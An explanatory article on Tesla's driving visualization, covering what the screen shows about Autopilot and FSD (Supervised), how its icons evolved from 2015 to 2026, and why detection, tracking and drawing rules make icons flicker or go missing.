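# Tesla's driving visualization as a guide to what Autopilot and Full Self-Driving perceive

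## What the screen shows and what an owner might learn from it

The driving visualization is the live picture of the road that a Tesla draws on one of its screens whenever the car is driving or ready to drive. It shows the owner's car surrounded by other vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and kerbs, which move roughly as the real ones do. A driver on a residential street might be using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the Tesla software that steers, brakes and navigates while a person supervises. She sees a man on the pavement near a crossing and glances at the screen to check whether he appears there. She moves her foot to the brake only if he doesn't.

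The driver glancing at the screen assumes that the picture shows what the software has detected, and so hints at what the car will do next. Tesla's wording encourages this assumption. *Instrument Panel*, a chapter of Tesla's Model S manual, describes the picture as the road "as detected by the Self-Driving components", and Tesla's *Car Status* uses the same phrase for the Model Y.

The position of the display depends on the model. In the Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck it takes up part of the central touchscreen, and in the Model 3 and Model Y the driver can widen it to fill the whole screen. In the Model S and Model X it appears on a separate instrument panel behind the steering wheel. Tesla built its last Model S and Model X in May 2026, and the Model 3 and Model Y already made up almost 97% of deliveries in 2025, according to Jalopnik's *End Of An Era* (2026). Most recent buyers therefore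 have to look to one side, away from the road, to see the display. Since November 2026, early-access users of FSD v15 have also had Reality View, which shows generated video instead of icons. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* compares it to a video game.

### Autopilot, FSD (Supervised) and the driver's job

Autopilot, the older of the two main driver-assistance packages Tesla has sold, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer. According to Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control maintains the car's speed and an adjustable distance from the vehicle in front. Autosteer adds steering within the lane. Tesla intends both for multi-lane roads with clear markings. Every new Tesla came with both features for nearly seven years. In January 2026 the company removed Autosteer from new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America, according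 to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Existing owners keep the features that came with their cars.

FSD (Supervised) is designed to drive the whole journey, on city streets as well as highways. It uses images from cameras on the front, rear and both sides of the car to build a model of the surrounding area, and runs neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to determine how to reach the destination. It drives through intersections and roundabouts, changes lanes without the driver's confirmation, stops at traffic lights and parks at the end. American subscribers pay $99 a month for it.

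The names on the screen changed in 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles had ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in its marketing was misleading. By mid-February Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, as the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Later that month a software update renamed Navigate on Autopilot, a highway route-following feature, to Navigate on Autosteer. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9* (2026) describe this as a change of name only. The settings tab that used to read "Autopilot" now reads "Self-Driving" and contains cruise control, Autosteer and FSD, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*. The tab's name therefore does not tell an owner which package is steering. In Europe,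 Tesla began selling FSD as "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany's transport ministry objected to the FSD name, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

The person at the wheel remains the driver under any of these names. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system on an industry scale from 0 to 5, according to TechSpot. At Level 2, the software can control steering and speed together, but a human has to supervise it throughout. Waymo's vehicles work at Level 4, with no human driver, inside mapped areas. Tesla tells owners in the Model 3 manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, "You are driving Model 3 at all times." The driver has to watch the road, take particular care at blind corners and crossings, and take over when necessary by braking, steering or pressing a button on the wheel. A cabin camera monitors the driver's attention.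 If the driver ignores a series of warnings, the software shuts off for the rest of the drive and records a "strikeout". Five strikeouts lead to a week's suspension. Tesla has promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars for 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

Supervising FSD is demanding, and people differ in how well they can do it. Tesla has promoted FSD to older drivers, including in a video featuring a 93-year-old. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, objected that slow reactions or poor eyesight make a person "a poor backup for the software" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). When FSD cannot steer, the car sounds a chime and displays a message telling the driver to take over. But Tesla also warns that FSD may, in rare cases, fail to slow or stop for a stop sign or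 traffic light, and a driver cannot count on a chime before such a failure. She needs some other warning, and the display is an obvious place to look for one.

### Perceiving, drawing and acting

The driver who checks the screen for the man at the crossing is treating what the software perceives, what the screen draws and what the car does as the same thing. The software uses sensor data to estimate what is around the car, perhaps that a person is standing eight metres ahead and to the right. The screen draws some of that estimate as a picture, while the car steers, brakes and accelerates in response to the estimate itself. Any of the three can differ from the others, as the man at the crossing shows.

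Tesla acknowledges that FSD uses camera data that may not appear in the visualization. The software may therefore account for a pedestrian while the screen shows an empty pavement. The car would then slow for him, and a driver looking only at the screen would think it was braking for nothing.

The screen may show a pedestrian and the car may still fail to yield to him. An icon is evidence that the software has detected something it classes as a person. It doesn't show whether the software also predicts that he will step into the road, or whether the car will brake in time. Tesla highlights some objects on the display and explains that these are the ones FSD is "actively controlling for" at that moment. Highlighting is therefore better evidence than a plain icon that the car is responding to a pedestrian, though the response may still be inadequate.

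The car's behaviour can also mislead the driver. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian but slows for a stop sign just beyond him. The driver feels the car brake as it approaches him and assumes it has detected him. She then expects it to brake for a pedestrian at the next crossing, where there is no stop sign.

These distinctions matter most after a failure. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a driver's report from August 2026 that a Tesla on FSD v14.3.7 had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and had nearly driven into a train. From the driver's seat, such a failure looks much the same whether the software never registered the crossing or registered it and drove on. The display would help only in the first case, where a gap in the picture might have given the driver a few seconds' notice. In the second, the picture could have looked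 correct all the way to the tracks.

### Flicker, phantom objects and missing objects

Owners who watch the display look for places where it differs from the view through the windscreen. Flicker is when an icon appears and vanishes, jumps about or changes type but the real object does not, such as when a parked van is shown as a lorry and then as a van again. A phantom object appears on the screen but is not on the road, such as a pedestrian where there is only a signpost. A missing object is one on the road that the screen does not show. Tesla warns Model S drivers that some vehicles may not appear on the instrument panel, so they should use their mirrors and look over their shoulders instead of relying on the display to check their blind spot.

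These terms all compare the screen with the road, so they don't describe what the software perceives. If a pedestrian is missing from the screen, the software may have failed to detect them, or it may have detected them and the display omitted them. The comparison also depends on what the driver sees, and she can be wrong. A figure she dismisses as a phantom may be a child behind a parked car whom she missed but a camera picked up.

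Some mismatches occur only because the screen has a limited set of icons. One dog icon represents both dogs and other animals of about that size, according to Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*. A fox shown as a dog is a real animal on the road, not a phantom, and the wrong label need not affect how the car treats it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

What a driver concludes from the screen affects her trust, which is her belief that the system will handle the situation, and her reliance, which is whether she leaves the task to the system or takes over. Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but a driver who distrusts FSD may still leave it in charge because she is tired, and one who trusts it completely may take over because her passenger is nervous.

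Calibration is the match between how much a driver relies on the system and what it can handle in the current situation. (Tesla also uses the word for setting up the car's cameras.) FSD might be reliable on an empty highway at noon but not at a crowded crossing in the rain, so a driver who relies on it equally in both is badly calibrated in at least one of them, even if her overall opinion of it is accurate.

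Two invented cases show how a driver can rely on the system too much or too little. In the first, a driver approaches a crossing at dusk, sees a pedestrian's icon on the screen, concludes that the car will yield, and rests both feet on the floor. The pedestrian steps out and the car keeps going. Nothing on the screen was false, but it contributed to her overreliance. In the second, the icon of a parked van keeps jumping sideways. The driver grabs the wheel and brakes, even though the car was already giving the van plenty of room, and the driver behind her has to brake hard.

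Failing to take over when necessary is the more serious error because it can kill someone, while a needless takeover is usually only a moment's annoyance. Tesla tells drivers that it expects them to take over and does not count it as improper use. The case against taking over at every doubt depends on how safe the system is compared with the driver alone. Tesla claims on its support page, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that cars with FSD engaged have seven times fewer major and minor collisions. If that held for a given owner, giving up on FSD because of a twitching icon would make her less safe. But as Lambert noted, the figure is a comparison with an estimated US average, so it does not show how the same owner would do in the same car without FSD. It also measures the software together with its supervisor, takeovers included, so it cannot show that fewer takeovers would be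 safe.

Lawyers have focused more on drivers who rely on the system too much. In 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million after finding Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal crash. White told Osmonbekov that the verdict could be a precedent if Tesla's marketing leads older drivers to trust FSD too much. A buyer may see that marketing a few times, but an owner sees the display on every drive, and the display could strengthen or correct a false impression of the system.

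### A question in two steps

Whether the display helps an owner supervise depends on two questions. The first is whether what it shows helps predict the car's mistakes. A flickering icon would do so if the car were more likely to make a mistake shortly after a flicker than at other times. Finding that some mistakes followed a flicker would not be enough, because icons may also flicker on many drives where nothing goes wrong.

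Suppose, for illustration, that FSD mishandles one crossing in a thousand and that a pedestrian icon flickers at one crossing in ten. A driver who takes over at every flicker will do so a hundred times in a thousand crossings. If flicker is unrelated to failure, she has a one-in-ten chance of catching the single failure. If every failure comes with a flicker, she will catch it, but ninety-nine of her hundred takeovers will still be unnecessary. After a few weeks, she might well stop reacting to flicker, even though it would help her catch failures.

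The other question is whether drivers use the display well. To benefit from a warning on the screen, a driver has to be looking at it when the warning appears, understand it, and act in time, and while she looks at the screen she is not watching the road. Federal investigators are already examining a similar question about FSD in general. In 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into Teslas running red lights with FSD engaged. It had initially identified six reports of crashes, four of them with injuries. According to Osmonbekov, the investigation is partly meant to establish "whether there was prior warning or adequate time for the driver to respond".

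## How the set of drawn objects grew, 2015 to 2026

The driving visualization began as a drawing of one lane and the traffic in it. By 2026 it included dogs, dustbins, traffic lights and golf carts. Tesla added most of these through software updates, but not to every car at once. Whether an owner received a new icon could depend on her car's computers, her country, a menu setting or whether she was in a test programme. So if the screen shows the cars at a junction but not the traffic light, she has to know whether her car can draw traffic lights before she concludes that the car missed one.

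The table lists the main additions. HW3, or Hardware 3, is a driving computer that Tesla introduced around April 2019. FSD Beta was the test version of the software that became FSD (Supervised).

| Date | Version | What the display added | Which cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 7.0 | The car's own lane and vehicles in it | First Autopilot cars |
| January 2016 | 7.1 | Vehicles in other lanes ahead; separate cars, trucks and motorcycles | First Autopilot cars |
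| October 2018 | 9.0 | Vehicles on all sides; bikes, light and heavy trucks | Cars with eight cameras |
| September 2019 | 10.0 | More object types and lane lines; adjustable view | General release |
| November 2019 | 2019.36.2.1 | Traffic cones | HW3; older cars from April 2020 |
| December 2019 | 2019.40.50 | Traffic lights, stop signs, road markings | HW3 with the preview on; US first |
| July 2021 | FSD Beta v9 | Brake lights, dogs, clearer junctions | About 2,000 testers |
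| May 2022 | FSD Beta 10.12 | Redesigned vehicles | Testers; other cars from 2022.16 |
| By September 2022 | FSD Beta 10.69.2 | Objects the software cannot identify | Testers |
| November 2025 | 2025.38.6 | Golf carts | At least some US cars |
| Spring 2026 | 2026.14 | European-style lorries | No FSD subscription needed |

### From one lane to the whole road

Autosteer reached the Model S in October 2015 with version 7.0. In its announcement, which Electronic Specifier published, Tesla promised drivers "intuitive access to the information their car is using to inform its actions". According to BikeWale, the instrument panel showed other vehicles only if they were in the car's own lane. Tesla explains in its manual for later Model S cars that the edges of the lane appear in blue when Autosteer can detect the markings.

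Version 7.1, released in January 2016, could draw several vehicles around the front of the car and had different graphics for cars, trucks and motorcycles. The purpose, according to Tesla's *Model S Software Release Notes v7.1* (2016), was to provide more information about the car's surroundings. The same update capped Autosteer's speed at 10 km/h above the speed limit on residential roads and roads without a centre divider.

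BikeWale reported that before the motorcycle icon appeared, Autopilot treated motorcycles as it treated cars, as obstacles to keep a set distance from. A rider whom the screen showed as a car could still affect the Tesla's speed.

The largest change to the early display came in October 2018 with version 9.0. In an announcement reprinted by Electrek (2018), Tesla said that all eight external cameras were now active. The screen could show vehicles beside and behind the car and several lanes on each side. Tesla had previously monitored blind spots with only ultrasonic sensors, which detect nearby objects with sound. Version 9.0 added the side and rear cameras, and the lane line on the screen turned red if the driver signalled while a vehicle was in the blind spot. Tesla wanted to give drivers "a more complete understanding of their surroundings".

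Tesla also listed bikes and motorcycles among the "new classes" of vehicle in version 9.0, even though version 7.1 had drawn motorcycles nearly three years earlier. Tesla had changed the Autopilot hardware around October 2016, and the newer cars had probably lost the older ones' ability to draw motorcycles as a separate class. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Improves Visibility & Safety With Autopilot’s New Full 360 Degree View* (2018) says that just before the update, motorcycles looked like cars that glitched in and out of the picture. The reviewer found them much better in version 9.0, but cautioned that Autopilot might be aware of a car that the screen did not show. Ten days after the release, Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, posted that he often saw strange bugs on the display when his car was stopped or moving slowly.

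Version 10, in September 2019, added more types of object and drew lane lines "in more environments", according to the release notes in Electrek (2019). The driver could drag the picture to change the angle or pinch it to zoom, and it soon returned to its usual position. The news site Teslarati reported that, around this time, oncoming vehicles began to stay on the screen until they had passed, and buses no longer looked like articulated lorries. It suggested that a bus icon might prompt a driver to watch for passengers on foot, especially at night.

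Pedestrians had also joined the display by November 2019, when Electrek's *Tesla updates driving visualization to detect traffic cones* listed them among the earlier additions. Update 2019.36.2.1 added traffic cones, at first only on HW3 cars. When Navigate on Autopilot was active, the car could also suggest a lane change to avoid the cones, or make the change itself if the owner had turned off confirmation. That response required the FSD package, according to Not Tesla App's *Update 2019.36.2.1*, so an HW3 car without the package could display a cone but would not offer to move around it.

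Some owners told Electrek that the software missed certain kinds of cone. The cone icon can also represent construction barrels and sometimes a mailbox, according to Not a Tesla App's catalogue of FSD icons. In April 2020, update 2020.12.10 brought cones to cars without HW3, according to EVBite. Those cars had the same cameras before and after the update, so the earlier lack of cones was due to software.

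### Traffic lights that would not stop the car

In December 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised owners a "Full Self-Driving sneak preview" for the holidays. Electrek's *First look at Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving Sneak Preview’* explained that the preview was a set of additions to the display. With update 2019.40.50, the display could draw traffic lights, stop signs and some road markings if the owner turned on "Full Self-Driving Visualization preview" in the Autopilot menu.

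Tesla warned in the release notes that the new icons did not replace an attentive driver and "will not stop the car". Only cars with HW3 received the preview, according to XAutoWorld's *Tesla rolls out cool new features and games*, and Musk expected free upgrades for older cars to begin in early 2020. Photographs posted by Steve Hamel, a Model 3 owner, showed dustbins, arrows painted on the road and traffic lights that changed colour, according to Teslarati. The preview was first available only in the United States. Tesla extended it to other regions in early 2020, according to Teslascope's *Release Notes*.

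The preview let owners see what Tesla was preparing, but it also displayed red lights in cars that would drive straight through them. Tesla was soon testing a feature that did respond, Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, with a small group of owners. When they turned it on, the display showed upcoming lights and signs, and the car slowed for them, even if the light was green. The car stopped at a red line shown on the screen unless the driver pushed down the gear selector or briefly pressed the accelerator, according to Teslascope's *Release Notes* for the early-access version. In spring 2020, then, a traffic light could appear on the screen whether or not the car would respond to it, so the driver had to know which feature she had turned on.

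The drawings were improving. Teslarati reported that after update 2020.12.5, a Model 3 owner noticed the display now drew arrows on directional traffic lights. Another owner, in Reno, Nevada, photographed his screen at a closed road, where it showed all three cones, a temporary stop sign and the person holding it. Electrek called the picture "a confidence builder", but acknowledged that drawing objects and acting on them were completely different things. The photograph shows that the software represented one complicated scene correctly. An owner would also need to know how often the display got such scenes wrong to judge how much confidence it deserved.

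### FSD Beta and the "mind of car"

Tesla began testing FSD Beta with selected drivers in October 2020. City streets required drawing more objects than highways did. Unlike other owners, the first testers saw coloured outlines of moving and stationary obstacles, a display that the website Not a Tesla App described as mainly a tool for finding faults in the software. Musk said a new style of drawing would better represent what the neural networks detected.

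That new style arrived with FSD Beta v9 on 10 July 2021. Musk called it "mind of car". Tesla described it more modestly in the release notes, as an expanded view with "additional surrounding information" to support FSD. When FSD was engaged in the Model S and Model X, the visualization filled more of the instrument panel and removed the apps on either side, as Nedelea reported in *Check Out Tesla FSD V9 And Its New ‘Mind Of Car’ Feature* (2021).

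Few people had this view. About 2,000 owners were in the early-access programme, most of them Tesla employees, according to Electrek. FSD cost $10,000 at the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, but buying it did not guarantee a place in the test. Musk planned to bring the view to every car with the FSD computer after v9's public release.

Testers quickly noticed that the cars on their screens had working brake lights. Ali's *FSD Beta V9 can render dogs and taillights* describes a video in which a light on the screen went out as the driver ahead released the brake. Musk replied that the software would "soon capture turn signals, hazards, ambulance/police lights & even hand gestures". The display could also draw dogs.

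Cars did not necessarily use the brake lights they drew. Loveday (2021), in *Tesla Vision Sees Brake Lights*, concluded from comments about the videos that cars did not yet seem to respond to the brake lights on their screens. Those comments are thin evidence, but if he was right, "mind of car" was a misleading name, because the picture included something that did not affect the driving. By September 2022, Not a Tesla App was describing brake lights as another cue for the car to slow down.

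Cars on FSD Beta had been reacting to speed bumps for several versions before version 10.4 drew them, according to Not a Tesla App's catalogue, so a driver would have felt the car slow for a bump that wasn't on the screen. Not a Tesla App also reported in 2022 that the software could already detect emergency vehicles, although the display had no icons for them.

### More detail, and more information

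In 2022 Tesla redesigned the vehicles on the screen. Saloon cars, which had resembled the Model S key fob, gained wheels, windows and a glass roof with FSD Beta 10.12 in May. Cars without FSD Beta received the new designs from update 2022.16, according to Not a Tesla App. Tesla also began to show open doors and turn signals, one of the additions Musk had promised a year earlier.

In version 10.10.2, before it added windows and wheels to the drawn vehicles, Tesla began to stretch or shrink each vehicle to match the dimensions the software had calculated. Until then, every bus on the screen had the same length. Windows and wheels make the picture more convincing, but they don't help a driver judge whether the software has estimated another vehicle's position or size correctly. Scaling is more useful for that. If a long bus on the road is drawn short on the screen, the software may have underestimated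 its length.

Other icons kept a fixed form. The display drew every traffic light with three lamps, however many the real one had, and could show only a few preset words painted on the road.

By September 2022, version 10.69.2 could also draw objects that the software had detected but could not identify. It drew them as piles of debris, whatever their real shape. The driver could then tell whether the car had missed an object or only failed to identify it.

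### Why two owners could see different pictures

In late April 2020, two Model 3s in the United States running the same update, 2020.12.10, could draw different objects even if neither owner was in Tesla's early-access programme. A 2018 car with Hardware 2.5 and a late-2019 car with the newer HW3 both showed traffic cones. Only the HW3 car could show traffic lights, and only if its owner had turned on the preview.

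The owner of the newer car could try changing the setting. If the traffic light then appeared on her screen, it had been missing because of the setting, although the software might not have been detecting the light before the change. The owner of the older car could not run this test. Her computer might not have been detecting traffic lights, or Tesla might not have displayed them.

What a car drew could also depend on its media control unit, the computer that runs the touchscreen and does not steer the car. For update 2020.8.1, Not a Tesla App lists both HW3 and MCU 2, the second version of that unit, as requirements for the preview. A Model S with HW3 and an older media control unit therefore had the required driving computer but could not draw the lights, so the missing icon was not evidence that the car perceived them less well.

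Release notes could differ even among cars with the right hardware. One version of the August 2020 notes, in Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.36* (2020), mentions traffic lights and road markings but not stop signs. An owner with that version had no reason to expect a stop sign on her screen, but could easily have mistaken its absence for a failure.

FSD Beta created a wider gap because it changed the driving software as well as the display. In July 2021, a tester might see a dog on her screen while her neighbour, in an identical car without FSD Beta, saw none. The neighbour's car might have detected the dog without drawing it, or, because it ran different software, might not have detected the dog at all. So a driver who knows that an icon is missing because of the car's licence still can't tell from that whether the car perceived the object.

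When an object is missing from the screen, the most useful comparison is with what the same car has drawn before. If an owner's screen has shown hundreds of traffic lights and one fails to appear, with the software and settings unchanged, the car has failed to detect it or to draw it. If her car has never drawn a traffic light, a missing one gives her no new information.

### The icon display just before v15

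In October 2025 a hacker who uses the name greentheonly found about fifteen new 3D models in Tesla's software. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD to Get New Visualizations for Emergency Vehicles, Buses, and More* (2025) reported that they included an ambulance, a fire engine, a school bus, a train, a pushchair and a person in a wheelchair. TeslaMagz's *Tesla’s Spring update starts rolling out new FSD 3D vehicle assets* later explained that none had been active when greentheonly found them, although an earlier article on the same fan site had presented them as already working. One of the new models, a golf cart, was in use by early November, when a Cybertruck's screen showed its owner's Smart car as a golf cart.

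When the software has no suitable model for an object, it uses the closest one available, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot visualization gets big upgrade with tons of new additions*. The article's writer passed an Amish family's horse and carriage in Pennsylvania and saw a small box truck on his screen. Trains appeared as a row of articulated lorries.

Tesla switched on its graphic for flat-fronted, European-style lorries with the 2026.14 update in spring 2026. Owners in Europe did not need an FSD subscription to see it. Teslarati reported that Tesla had kept the graphic off until data from its cars confirmed that the software could recognise these lorries with high confidence, and that it had done the same with horses and golf carts. If so, a car might have recognised most flat-fronted lorries for months while its screen still showed them all as American ones.

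The same spring update improved the image of the owner's car and the scene around it when parked, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*. TeslaMagz attributed the sharper graphics to Unreal Engine, software for making video games, and reported that only recent versions of the Model 3 and Model Y had them. In the summer, Tesla added a choice of zoom levels for the driving visualization, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.2* (2026).

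When TeslaMagz reported on the spring update, Tesla had still not released most of the models from October 2025, including the ambulance, fire engine, pushchair and wheelchair.

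## How a detection becomes an icon, and why icons flicker

A Tesla can detect an ambulance but draw an ordinary car, as Singh reported in *Tesla Holiday Update Wishlist* in late 2024. The software reduces the video from eight cameras to a list of objects, then draws each one using a model from a small library. This process loses information, and several of its steps can make an icon jump or vanish while the real object stays still.

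In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Elon Musk*, Musk said that the software turns sensor data into what Tesla calls vector space, a three-dimensional map of objects and their properties, and that the display draws from that map. He called the display "a health check on the vehicle's perception of reality", which drivers could do by comparing the screen with the view out of the window.

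A neural network processes the camera frames and produces detections, each with a position, size, class (such as "bus") and confidence. Tracking links the detections from one frame to the next. A rule then selects which objects to draw, and a graphics engine places a 3D model for each. Tesla has publicly explained much of the camera and network stages, but has not published its drawing rule or the confidence levels the rule uses.

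*Tesla AI day 2021* transcribes the fullest account of the networks, a talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led Autopilot's vision team. The talk is out of date because Tesla has since moved FSD to end-to-end driving, but the company has not described in similar detail how the newer software supplies the icon display.

### From camera frames to detections

According to Karpathy, each camera produced about 36 images a second, each measuring 1,280 by 960 pixels. But in December 2020 the hacker greentheonly opened a developer view in a Tesla and found that the vision software was running "far from 36fps nominal", according to his post in Futurism. At 36 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves nearly 40 centimetres between frames. At half that rate it moves nearly 80 centimetres, so its icon jumps further.

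Around 2017, Tesla's network analysed each image separately. It first picked out features at several scales, from fine detail in small patches to the layout of the whole scene, and combined them. For example, a smudge of a few pixels is more likely to be a car if it lies where a highway meets the horizon. Separate branches then used these features to detect cars, traffic lights, lanes and so on.

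The branch for cars divided the image into a grid. For each position, it gave a yes or no for whether a car was there and, if yes, the car's location, size and type. A yes or no like this normally comes from comparing a detection confidence, a number from 0 to 1, with a cut-off. *SqueezeDet* (2017) describes a detector for self-driving cars, built outside Tesla, that follows a common pattern in which the network computes many boxes, each with a category, and then filters them. If a pedestrian's box scores slightly too low, the later steps have no pedestrian to draw.

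The confidence is only an estimate. Detections with a confidence of 0.9 may be correct more or less often than nine times in ten, especially for objects unlike those in the network's training data.

The network also has to assign each object a class. Not a Tesla App, describing an early version of FSD Beta, inferred that the screen probably showed whichever class had the highest probability at that moment. Suppose a large vehicle scores 0.46 as a lorry, 0.44 as a bus and 0.10 as a van. The driver sees a lorry icon, with no sign that a bus was almost as likely. If the first two scores swap in the next frame, the icon changes to a bus, although the network's estimate has hardly changed.

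### Placing the object on the road

A box in a camera image shows the direction of a car but not how far away it is. To place the car on the display, the software must estimate this distance, and small errors in the image can become large errors in the car's estimated position. Karpathy showed detected kerbs that looked accurate in the camera images but became badly distorted when Tesla projected them into vector space.

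Distant icons are likely to be shakier than near ones, even when the network detects the cars with high confidence, because the same small error in the image causes a larger error in distance when a car is farther away. Suppose a camera sits 1.4 metres above a flat road and the software calculates a car's distance from how far below the horizon its tyres appear. An error of 0.04 degrees, about one pixel in a camera with a 50-degree view, shifts the calculated position of a car 20 metres away by about 20 centimetres. At 80 metres, the same error shifts it by about 3 metres, because the shift grows with the square of the distance. Tesla's networks use more clues than this, and the company has not published how large their errors are.

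Errors in distance also cause errors in speed. A network that analyses one frame at a time cannot measure speed, so Tesla had to calculate it from the change in estimated distance. At 36 frames a second, if a parked car's estimated distance changed by 20 centimetres from one frame to the next, the car would appear to be moving at about 26 km/h. Karpathy said that networks using video made the speed estimates almost as good as radar's.

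A vehicle passing close to the Tesla causes another problem as it moves from one camera's view to another's. In one of Karpathy's examples, a car spanned five of the eight cameras. None of them had the whole car in view, so the software had to merge five partial estimates of its position and size. He said "a lot of jank" entered the predictions as vehicles, especially very large ones, crossed the boundaries between cameras. On the display, such errors could make a passing lorry lurch sideways or briefly split in two.

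Tesla's solution was to feed all eight images into one network that produced its estimates directly in vector space. For each position around the car, the network calculated which parts of which images were relevant. Tesla also corrected for small differences in how the cameras pointed from car to car by converting each image to the view from a standard virtual camera. Karpathy said the new network had much less trouble with vehicles crossing camera boundaries.

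The older method may have remained in use for some time. Fox (2020) lists a developer setting in FSD Beta called "Use per-cam 3D Mov Objs (Always)". The name suggests that the test software could still detect moving objects camera by camera, though it doesn't show which method a particular owner's car used.

### Linking one frame to the next

Each detection describes a single moment. To show one car driving past instead of a series of unrelated cars, the software has to match each new detection to an object it is already tracking. A typical tracker predicts where each object should be in the next frame, looks for a detection near that spot and, if it finds one, keeps the same identification number. Tesla has not published its matching method, but green found identification numbers of this kind in data he extracted from the software in 2018.

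He posted videos of that data on the Tesla Motors Club forum, in *Seeing the world in autopilot, part deux*. When another member asked whether the flickering boxes came from his own presentation, green replied that they "are NOT artifacts". A box that vanished and came back had a new number, so the software had lost the object and was treating it as a different one. Green added that lane lines flickered for the same reason and that drivers could see this on the instrument panel. At least some of the flicker on owners' screens in 2018 therefore began in perception, before Tesla's graphics software drew anything.

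Objects that pass behind others are particularly hard to track. Karpathy demonstrated this with two cars that disappeared briefly behind passing traffic. The single-frame network dropped both as soon as they were out of sight. When they were partly visible again, it estimated their positions badly from the visible parts. A network with a memory of earlier frames kept both cars in place throughout.

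That memory stored features from the images about every 27 milliseconds. It also stored them each time the car had travelled a set distance, because otherwise a Tesla waiting at a red light could lose the lane markings it had passed on the way in. An icon can therefore represent a car that no camera can currently see. This usually makes the picture more accurate, since a car hidden behind a bus is usually still there. But if the car turned into a side street while out of sight, its icon could remain on the screen for a moment. Remembered and visible cars have the same icon, so the driver cannot tell them apart.

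### The rule for drawing

Even with a perfect tracker, the software needs a rule for how high the confidence must be before an object appears on the screen. That rule can determine whether an icon flickers or stays steady. Suppose a pedestrian stands beside the road, and the network gives these invented confidences over ten frames.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
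| Confidence | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Draw at 0.50 or above | icon | icon | none | icon | none | icon | none | icon | none | icon |
| Draw from 0.55, erase below 0.45 | icon | icon | icon | icon | icon | icon | icon | icon | icon | icon |

With a single cut-off at 0.50, the icon switches on or off eight times in less than a third of a second, at 36 frames a second. With two cut-offs, the icon appears once the confidence reaches 0.55 and stays until it falls below 0.45. In the example, the confidence never falls that low, so the icon never switches. Engineers call this approach hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

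The network's estimates are the same under both drawing rules, but icons flicker under the first and stay steady under the second. A driver who sees the flicker may conclude that the software is having trouble detecting objects. Tesla could therefore reduce flicker in an update by changing the drawing rule, without improving perception.

The steadier rule removes some of the flicker, but it can show an icon late or keep it on the screen after the pedestrian has gone. If the sequence had begun at the second frame, with a confidence of 0.52, the pedestrian would not have appeared until the tenth, whereas the single cut-off would have shown him immediately. And if he had walked away and the confidence had settled at 0.46 because of a signpost behind him, the steadier rule would have left his icon on the screen. Both errors are harder for a driver to notice than flicker.

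How often the screen updates also affects whether the icon stays steady. With a single cut-off at 0.50, using only the even-numbered frames in the example would produce a steady icon, because all five of their confidences are above the cut-off, while using only the odd-numbered frames would make the pedestrian appear once and then vanish.

Whichever rule Tesla uses, the icon doesn't show how confident the system is in a detection. A pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.55 looks as solid as one detected at 0.99. In the 2019 interview, the host, Lex Fridman, asked Musk whether Tesla had considered showing some of the uncertainty to help people understand computer vision. Musk said that he always looked at the developers' views in his own car, one of which drew boxes and labels around recognised objects. He thought most people "would not know what they're looking at". Tesla had designed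 the owners' display so that someone with no knowledge of computer vision could check whether the car recognised what was around it.

His argument has some force, since a row of changing percentages would be hard to read while driving. But Tesla could instead fade an icon as confidence in the detection fell, and it already uses colour for other purposes. In 2022, according to Not a Tesla App, a vehicle turned dark grey if the Tesla was using it as a guide, blue if it was in or about to enter the Tesla's path, and red if the situation required immediate action. A pedestrian could flash red if the car was approaching too quickly. These colours indicate how important an object is to the driving, but not how likely it is to be there.

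### From a class to a stock model

In the last step, a graphics engine takes an object's class, position, direction and size, fetches the matching 3D model and places it in the scene. According to Carscoops, green said in August 2025 that Tesla's display ran on the Godot engine, and that files for an Unreal Engine replacement were already reaching some Model S and Model X cars. Tesla now acknowledges in its Model Y manual that the car uses Unreal Engine, but does not say there which parts of the screen depend on it. A better engine can add reflections and shadows to a bus, but it does not improve the software's ability to recognise buses.

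The engine can only draw the models Tesla gives it. In September 2022 there were seven for vehicles: motorcycles, saloon cars, people carriers and SUVs, pickups, small trucks, articulated lorries, and buses. Bicycles had a separate model, but trams had none, so the display had to draw a tram as something else or leave it out. Pedestrians are also simplified. Someone walking appears as a figure with a walking animation, which cannot show whether the person is looking at a phone.

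When the display has no model for an object, it may substitute the nearest one, which can change how many objects appear as well as what they look like. Singh reported in 2025 that the display usually showed a trailer as an extra vehicle or a truck, even though the car could detect the trailer accurately. A driver behind a car towing a small trailer might see two vehicles on her screen. Trailers, trains and gates were among the additions owners requested most often. A gate has no obvious substitute among cars and lorries, so a Tesla could detect one across a private road and still show the road as clear.

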